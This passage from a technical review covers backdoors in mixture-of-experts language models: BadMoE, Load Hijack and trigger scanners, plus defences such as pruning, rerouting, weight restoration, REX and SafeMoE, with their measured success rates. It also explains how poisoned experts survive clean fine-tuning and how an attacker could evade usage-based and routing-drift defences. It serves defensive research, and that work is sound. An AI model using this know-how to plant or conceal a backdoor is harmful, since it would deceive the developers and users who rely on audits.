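Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner only on dense models, with between 270 million and 14 billion parameters. It uses only text, output probabilities and attention, so it doesn't obviously depend on a dense design. BadMoE would be a natural next test because it also has a fixed trigger. Wang and colleagues say they have released the weight changes from their attack, which would make the test fairly easy for defenders to run.

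The scanner doesn't always have to recover the trigger exactly. In the smallest model, a single token from the trigger set off the backdoor about half the time. Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could train the model to ignore inexact triggers.

Triggers without fixed wording are harder to find this way. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the memorisation idea on a backdoor that responds to obsessive enthusiasm for a fictional series. Only one of 512 generated samples was related to it. The test used short samples and one sampling setting, not Microsoft's full procedure, but it suggests a broad topic is less likely to appear in the output than a memorised phrase.

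An auditor can also look for internal features that different backdoors share. *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (2026) applies this approach to backdoors with different triggers and behaviours, planted by fine-tuning or by direct weight editing. If backdoors in MoE models share the same features, an auditor could build a detector without having seen the particular attack.

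There is still little evidence from MoE models. Russinovich (2026), in *What the Model Cannot See*, tested an audit on models including two backdoored MoE models, but the audit can only check triggers the auditor already suspects.

### Finding the expert without a reference

Even if a scanner finds a backdoor, it may not reveal which experts carry it. An auditor with a working trigger could disable experts one at a time and see when the attack stops, but this could miss a backdoor that survives the loss of any single expert. Without a trigger or a reference checkpoint to compare against, the auditor would have to look for experts that seem unusual.

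*WoE Wrote It?* (2026), a study of watermarking, suggests that a poisoned expert is difficult to find in a finished model. It describes a way to hide an ownership mark in three experts, then tests whether someone with only the marked checkpoint could find those experts. The search ranks experts by how much rerouting their tokens changes the model's predictions, how consistently their output favours the same words, and how unusual their weight matrices are.

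The highest-ranked marked expert under any of these measures was 17th of 104 candidates in OLMoE and 26th of 169 in a DeepSeek model. A random order would put the first of the three marked experts at about 26th and 43rd on average, respectively, so the measures were only modestly better than guessing. Finding all three required checking 66 candidates in OLMoE and 107 in the DeepSeek model.

A poisoned expert with very large outputs might be easier to find than a watermark, but those outputs appear when the trigger is present, so an auditor who lacks the trigger may never see them.

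## Can a poisoned expert be removed or repaired?

A defender who knows which experts are poisoned, and has clean copies of their weights, can stop the BadMoE attack completely. But general defences that need only clean data left the attack working on at least 81.5% of triggered prompts in Mixtral. Deleting rarely used experts stopped it but badly damaged the model. Some newer designs confine unwanted learning to a removable part of the model or stop the routing from drifting, but their published tests don't include a backdoor.

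### Defences that need only clean data

Wang and colleagues tried six general defences on a Mixtral model that BadMoE had backdoored to insult the user. None of them requires the defender to know the trigger or the poisoned experts:

- ONION deletes improbable words from the prompt before the model reads it.
- Clean fine-tuning continues training on ordinary examples.
- Pruning sets weights that seem unimportant to zero.
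- Quantisation stores each weight less precisely, here in four bits.
- Decoding defences change how the model picks each word from its output probabilities.
- CROW fine-tunes the model so that its internal vectors change smoothly from layer to layer, on the theory that a trigger makes them jump.

The table shows the attack success rate (ASR) after each defence. The last column gives an automated grader's score, from 1 to 10, for the BadMoE model's replies to ordinary prompts.

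| Defence | BadNets | VPI | Sleeper | BadMoE | BadMoE: reply quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.5% | 96.5% | 99.0% | 100.0% | 5.89 |
| ONION | 36.5% | 46.5% | 67.0% | 96.0% | 5.08 |
| Clean fine-tuning | 90.0% | 76.0% | 86.5% | 98.5% | 5.96 |
| Pruning | 82.0% | 19.5% | 11.0% | 85.5% | 5.50 |
| Quantisation | 97.5% | 98.5% | 99.0% | 99.0% | 5.90 |
| Decoding | 94.5% | 95.5% | 98.0% | 98.0% | 5.64 |
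| CROW | 34.0% | 0.0% | 36.0% | 81.5% | 5.31 |

Quantisation and decoding had almost no effect on any of the four attacks. CROW was the most effective against BadMoE, but the backdoor still worked four times out of five. ONION and CROW also made ordinary replies worse, in ONION's case because it deletes words that the model needs.

Wang and colleagues suggest that BadMoE survives fine-tuning, pruning and CROW because ordinary text seldom reaches the two experts it poisons, but the other three attacks trained the same two experts. BadNets, whose trigger is a rare sequence of tokens, survived pruning nearly as well as BadMoE. Each figure comes from a single training run, so small differences mean little.

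### Why clean fine-tuning changes so little

A rarely used expert gets few corrections from clean text. Suppose a defender fine-tunes on 4,000 examples of 100 tokens each for three passes, or 1.2 million tokens in all. An average OLMoE expert would process 150,000 of them. Expert 14, one of BadMoE's targets in OLMoE, has a usage of 0.3%, so it would process only 3,600.

In Mixtral, the targeted expert 5 would process about 235,000 of the same tokens. Yet after Wang and colleagues fine-tuned the backdoored Mixtral on 4,000 clean examples for three passes, the ASR was still 92.5%. The model never produced the insult without the trigger, so nothing in its ordinary behaviour showed that the backdoor had survived.

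A second explanation also covers busy experts. In the simplified example used earlier, poisoning changes an expert's output by $\Delta(x) = \max(0,\ s(x) - 3)\,v$, where $s(x)$ measures traces of the trigger. The gradient for the planted direction $v$ is then proportional to

$$\max(0,\ s(x) - 3)$$

An ordinary token with $s(x) = 1$ makes this zero, so it doesn't correct $v$ even if it passes through the expert. Real networks don't separate the two cases as cleanly, and clean training can still slowly weaken a backdoor. But if this analysis is roughly right, sending more clean text through a suspect expert would help less than one might expect. Fine-tuning on triggered prompts paired with correct answers should work much better, but the defender would first have to recover the trigger.

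The published tests of whether the poisoning persists used LoRA fine-tuning and four-bit quantisation. Wang and colleagues did not test full fine-tuning, preference training or merging with other models.

### Fine-pruning on image models

Fine-pruning combines two of these defences. The defender removes neurons that stay inactive on clean data, in the hope that the backdoor is stored there, then briefly fine-tunes the model to recover lost accuracy. Te Lintelo and colleagues tested it on V-MoE with a small square trigger and a poisoning rate of 0.1%. They pruned neurons inside the experts, then fine-tuned the model for five passes through the data.

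| Stage | Ordinary placement: clean accuracy | Ordinary placement: ASR | BadPatches: clean accuracy | BadPatches: ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the defence | 92.0% | 63.6% | 91.7% | 93.3% |
| 10% of neurons pruned | 88.4% | 61.2% | 88.1% | 92.8% |
| Then fine-tuned | 91.5% | 4.5% | 91.1% | 35.2% |
| 30% of neurons pruned | 74.5% | 62.1% | 73.8% | 91.5% |
| Then fine-tuned | 90.8% | 4.1% | 90.1% | 31.4% |

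Pruning alone barely reduced the ASR, even when it lowered clean accuracy by 18 points. Te Lintelo and colleagues suggest that the backdoor shares neurons with ordinary image features, because BadPatches puts the trigger on the main object in the picture. Nearly all of the reduction in ASR came from fine-tuning, and without a comparison with fine-tuning alone, it's unclear whether pruning contributed anything.

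The BadPatches backdoor started with a higher ASR than the ordinary one and was also harder to remove. It kept about a third of its original ASR after the full defence, compared with about 7% for the ordinary backdoor. In an earlier version of the study, fine-pruning cut the ASR of an ordinary square trigger from about 97% to about 2% in a small pMoE model, but that result is a poor guide to how the defence handles a trigger designed with the router in mind.

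Fine-tuning helped far more here than in Mixtral. One reason may be that clean pictures regularly reach the experts that process the main object, so fine-tuning gives them plenty of correction. But the studies also differ in model type, attack and amount of fine-tuning.

### Deleting or bypassing rarely used experts

A defender who suspects an attack like BadMoE can measure expert usage on clean text and target the least-used experts, without knowing the trigger or having a reference checkpoint. Wang and colleagues tested two versions of this defense.

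The first method deletes, in every MoE layer, all experts whose usage falls below 25% in Mixtral or 12.5% in OLMoE. Those thresholds are each model's average expert usage, so this is much more drastic than removing a few idle experts. In a layer with four experts whose usages are 0.7, 0.8, 0.1 and 0.4, the average is 0.5, so the defender would delete the last two.

The second version, rerouting, blocks experts without changing the weights. The defender ranks the experts in each layer by their usage on 100 ordinary prompts, then blocks the two least-used in Mixtral or the eight least-used in OLMoE. For example, if a top-2 router gives four experts the scores 1, −1, 2 and 0 and the defender blocks expert 3, the router picks experts 1 and 4 instead of 1 and 3.

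| Model | Remedy | ASR | Reply quality | Dialogue summaries (ROUGE-1) | Product classification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral | None | 100.0% | 5.89 | 38.22 | 74.83% |
| Mixtral | Deletion | 0.0% | 3.27 | 29.81 | 46.33% |
| Mixtral | Rerouting | 18.0% | 5.30 | 35.98 | 56.33% |
| OLMoE | None | 100.0% | 5.43 | 31.56 | 52.00% |
| OLMoE | Deletion | 0.0% | 2.93 | 5.90 | 24.00% |
| OLMoE | Rerouting | 0.5% | 4.47 | 22.09 | 47.00% |

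Deletion stopped the attack but left OLMoE almost unable to summarise. Rerouting did much less damage on every measure.

Rerouting should hurt performance less in a model with many small experts. Blocking two of Mixtral's eight experts removes a quarter of the experts in each layer, while blocking eight of OLMoE's 64 removes an eighth. Mixtral also uses only two experts per token, so rerouting one replaces half of the token's expert computation, whereas an OLMoE token that loses one of its eight experts keeps the other seven.

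The measured losses only partly support this argument. On product classification, Mixtral lost 18.5 points of accuracy and OLMoE lost 5.0. But OLMoE lost more on summaries, 9.5 points to Mixtral's 2.2, and more in reply quality. A likely reason is that an expert can be little used on the calibration prompts but essential for another task. One OLMoE expert, for example, was little used on general instructions but was the most used in its layer on dialogue summaries. A defender should therefore measure usage on all the kinds of text that the model will serve.

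The remaining 18.0% in Mixtral is surprising, because the attack never worked when the researchers set both target experts' outputs to zero. Rerouting may have missed one of the targets. Usage in Mixtral is fairly even, so a different set of prompts could easily change which two experts are used least.

An attacker who expects this defence can also choose other experts. Blocking OLMoE's eight least-used experts would miss the poisoned pair, which ranked 35th and 55th of 64 in usage on general instructions. Deleting every expert with below-average usage would remove them, but few users would accept the damage to the model. Neither method would remove a backdoor in a layer's most-used experts, where BadMoE also worked well.

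### Restoring weights from a reference checkpoint

With a reference checkpoint, the defender can copy the original weights back into the suspect experts. Restoring BadMoE's two target experts this way cut its ASR to zero in the tests described earlier.

The defender needs an authentic copy of the exact model that the attacker started from, and a way to choose which experts to restore. For BadMoE, the audit's ranking of experts by weight change is enough to make that choice. The defender doesn't have to decide whether a change was malicious, because restoring an unpoisoned expert only discards what it learned in fine-tuning.

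This advantage disappears if the attacker trains every expert, because restoring them all from the reference model would discard much of what made the new checkpoint worth downloading. Load Hijack doesn't alter the experts, so the defender would have to restore the routers instead.

A defender who wants to keep some of the fine-tuning could mix the two sets of weights:

$$W_i(\lambda) = (1-\lambda)\,W_i^{\text{suspect}} + \lambda\,W_i^{\text{reference}}$$

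Setting $\lambda = 1$ restores the expert fully. Setting $\lambda = 0.5$ might shrink the planted change in the expert's output by about half, which may or may not change the model's answer. Wang and colleagues list this kind of mixing and capping the size of experts' outputs as possible remedies.

Capping an expert's output limits $\Gamma$, the term in the routing-mass bound for the size of the change a poisoned expert can make. It looks most promising for DeepSeek-MoE's expert 45, whose output grew about fifteenfold on triggered prompts. In Mixtral, the corresponding output only doubled, so a cap low enough to limit the poisoned expert's effect would probably also interfere with ordinary text.

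The organiser has no clean version of a contributed expert to restore, so they would have to remove the expert or retrain it, as in the safety training that worked against MoEvil.

### An expert that absorbs noise

A developer can also plan for bad data before training. *Noise-Robustness Through Noise* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) describes LoPE, a method in which one expert learns from deliberately corrupted data and is then switched off. The paper calls this a "poisoning expert", but "noise expert" is clearer because the expert is part of the defence.

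LoPE's experts are small LoRA adapters attached to a dense model. Each has its own matrix $B_i$, and they all share a matrix $A$. Training has two stages:

1. The developer corrupts the training data by shuffling words, inserting and deleting characters, and adding random numbers to the token vectors. Only the noise expert and the shared matrix learn from this data.
2. The developer freezes the noise expert and trains the other experts, the shared matrix and the router on the data as it originally came.

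When the model is in use, the noise expert is masked and the others receive slightly more weight to make up for its absence.

The researchers fine-tuned Llama-2 7B on about 5,200 instructions after adding 5% noise. LoPE scored 44.42% on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, compared with 43.08% for HydraLoRA, a similar method without a noise expert. On a set of easy science questions, LoPE scored 60.49% and HydraLoRA 56.26%. Masking the noise expert raised average accuracy on two commonsense tests from 60.75% to 62.66%.

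These are modest gains against random errors. LoPE probably wouldn't stop a backdoor, because a backdoor is a consistent pattern. Any poisoned examples in the original dataset remain in the second stage, when the noise expert is frozen and the ordinary experts are learning. The ordinary experts could therefore learn the backdoor, and masking the noise expert wouldn't remove it.

### Moving knowledge into removable experts

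*Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (Jin, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes REX, a method that tries to gather hazardous knowledge into new experts that the developer can remove before releasing the model. REX adds eight experts to every layer of a finished MoE, starting them as copies of the experts that the model uses more for hazardous text than for general text.

The developer then trains the model on both kinds of text. Hazardous text can update only the new experts and the routers. For general text, the developer sets the new experts' router scores to minus infinity, so only the original experts process it. Extra penalties push the routers to send hazardous text to the new experts and keep general text away from them.

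After removing the new experts, the developer cleans up the remaining model with a light version of RMU, which scrambles the model's internal vectors for hazardous text while keeping those for general text stable.

Jin and colleagues measured hazardous knowledge with WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test related to biological weapons on which guessing scores 25%. After the cleanup, removing the added experts from Qwen3.5-35B-A3B lowered its WMDP-Bio score from 80.8% to 32.4% and its MMLU score from 80.1% to 77.2%. Without the cleanup, the model still scored 62.9% on WMDP-Bio after the experts were removed, so much of the knowledge had remained outside them.

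A control experiment on another model, Intern-S2, shows that the choice of experts matters. Removing the added experts lowered the score from 79.4% to 64.3% before any cleanup, while removing the same number of randomly chosen original experts left it at 78.9%.

The researchers also tested whether the knowledge came back after fine-tuning on 250 million tokens of general instructions with the life-science material removed.

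| Version of Qwen3.5 | WMDP-Bio before fine-tuning | WMDP-Bio after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 83.2% | 84.0% |
| RMU alone | 44.1% | 78.3% |
| REX, fine-tuned without the added experts | 32.4% | 63.0% |
| REX, fine-tuned with the added experts, which were then removed | 32.4% | 42.8% |

The main result, in the last row, depends on having the added experts during fine-tuning. A developer can put them back, fine-tune, and remove them again. Someone who downloads the public version doesn't have them, so the 63.0% in the row above is a better guide to what their fine-tuning might restore.

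REX also needs examples of what it should isolate, and a developer who could label the poisoned examples would simply delete them. The design could be more useful for isolating a whole source that the developer doesn't trust. If text from that source could update only the added experts and the routers, any backdoor it planted would probably depend on those experts and disappear when they were removed. Removing them would also discard everything useful learned from that source, so this would make sense mainly as a precaution. Jin and colleagues tested REX on biological and cybersecurity knowledge, and a backdoor could behave differently.

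### Keeping the routing from drifting

*Defending MoE LLMs against Harmful Fine-Tuning via Safety Routing Alignment* (Kim, Song and colleagues, 2025) introduces SafeMoE, which protects the router's behaviour while a developer fine-tunes a model on data that may contain harmful examples. Models trained to refuse harmful requests tend to send those requests to particular experts. The researchers found that fine-tuning changes this routing, even when the data are harmless, and that larger changes go with more harmful answers.

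They measure the change, or drift, by comparing the router's weights before and after fine-tuning. If $p_i$ is the original weight of expert $i$ for a harmful request and $q_i$ the new one, the drift in one layer is

$$D = \sum_{i=1}^{N} p_i \ln \frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

Suppose two experts have original routing weights of 0.7 and 0.3. If fine-tuning changes them to 0.5 and 0.5, the drift is 0.08. If it reverses them to 0.3 and 0.7, the drift is 0.34. SafeMoE computes this drift at the last token of 100 harmful requests and periodically trains the model to reduce it. The developer needs the original model's routing on those requests, but not a list of the experts responsible for refusals.

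In the main test, the researchers fine-tuned OLMoE on 5,000 dialogue summaries mixed with 500 harmful examples. Without a defence, the fine-tuned model gave unsafe answers to 62.0% of harmful requests. SafeMoE reduced this to 5.0%, while the best of four other defences reduced it to 13.0%. SafeMoE lowered the summaries' ROUGE-1 score slightly, from 49.3 to 48.9, and training took about 2% longer. It was less effective when the task was writing database queries, reducing unsafe answers from 64.0% to 17.0%.

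The method also worked on five larger models fine-tuned on only harmful examples. They gave unsafe answers 67.0% to 84.0% of the time without it and 2.0% to 8.0% of the time with it. It worked even when fine-tuning could change all of OLMoE's weights, which suggests that routing plays a large part in how these models refuse.

The harmful fine-tuning in these tests had no trigger, and a triggered backdoor could easily escape the penalty. SafeMoE checks the routing of 100 known requests, none of which would contain the attacker's trigger. Load Hijack's final step trains the router to behave normally on ordinary text while still redirecting triggered text, so low drift on known requests doesn't rule out an attack. BadMoE doesn't need to change the router's weights. SafeMoE also works only if the person running the fine-tuning chooses to use it, so it doesn't protect against someone who uploads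 a tampered checkpoint.

### Checking where a checkpoint came from

Wang and colleagues recommend checking a model's origin and integrity before using it. The usual tool is a checksum, a short string computed from the model file. Altering even one weight changes the checksum. A publisher can sign the checksum with a private key, and users can verify the signature with the matching public key. If an attacker changes the file on a download site, the check fails, and the user can repair the model completely by downloading the publisher's version.

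A valid signature doesn't make the signer trustworthy. BadMoE's attacker offers the tampered model as a new and improved version, and could sign it under their own name. The user has to check who signed the model and decide whether to trust that party's training as well as its files. An organiser who accepts contributed experts has to do the same, but signatures would at least record who supplied each expert, which would help if one later turned out to be poisoned.

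Publishers could also sign a separate checksum for each expert and router. At 32 bytes each, the expert checksums would take up about 8 kilobytes for Mixtral and 2.6 megabytes for Kimi K3. A user could then identify the changed experts without downloading the whole reference model, and download only the original weights needed to restore them. This would work only if the altered model stored its weights in the same numerical format as the original, because converting them to a lower precision would change every checksum.
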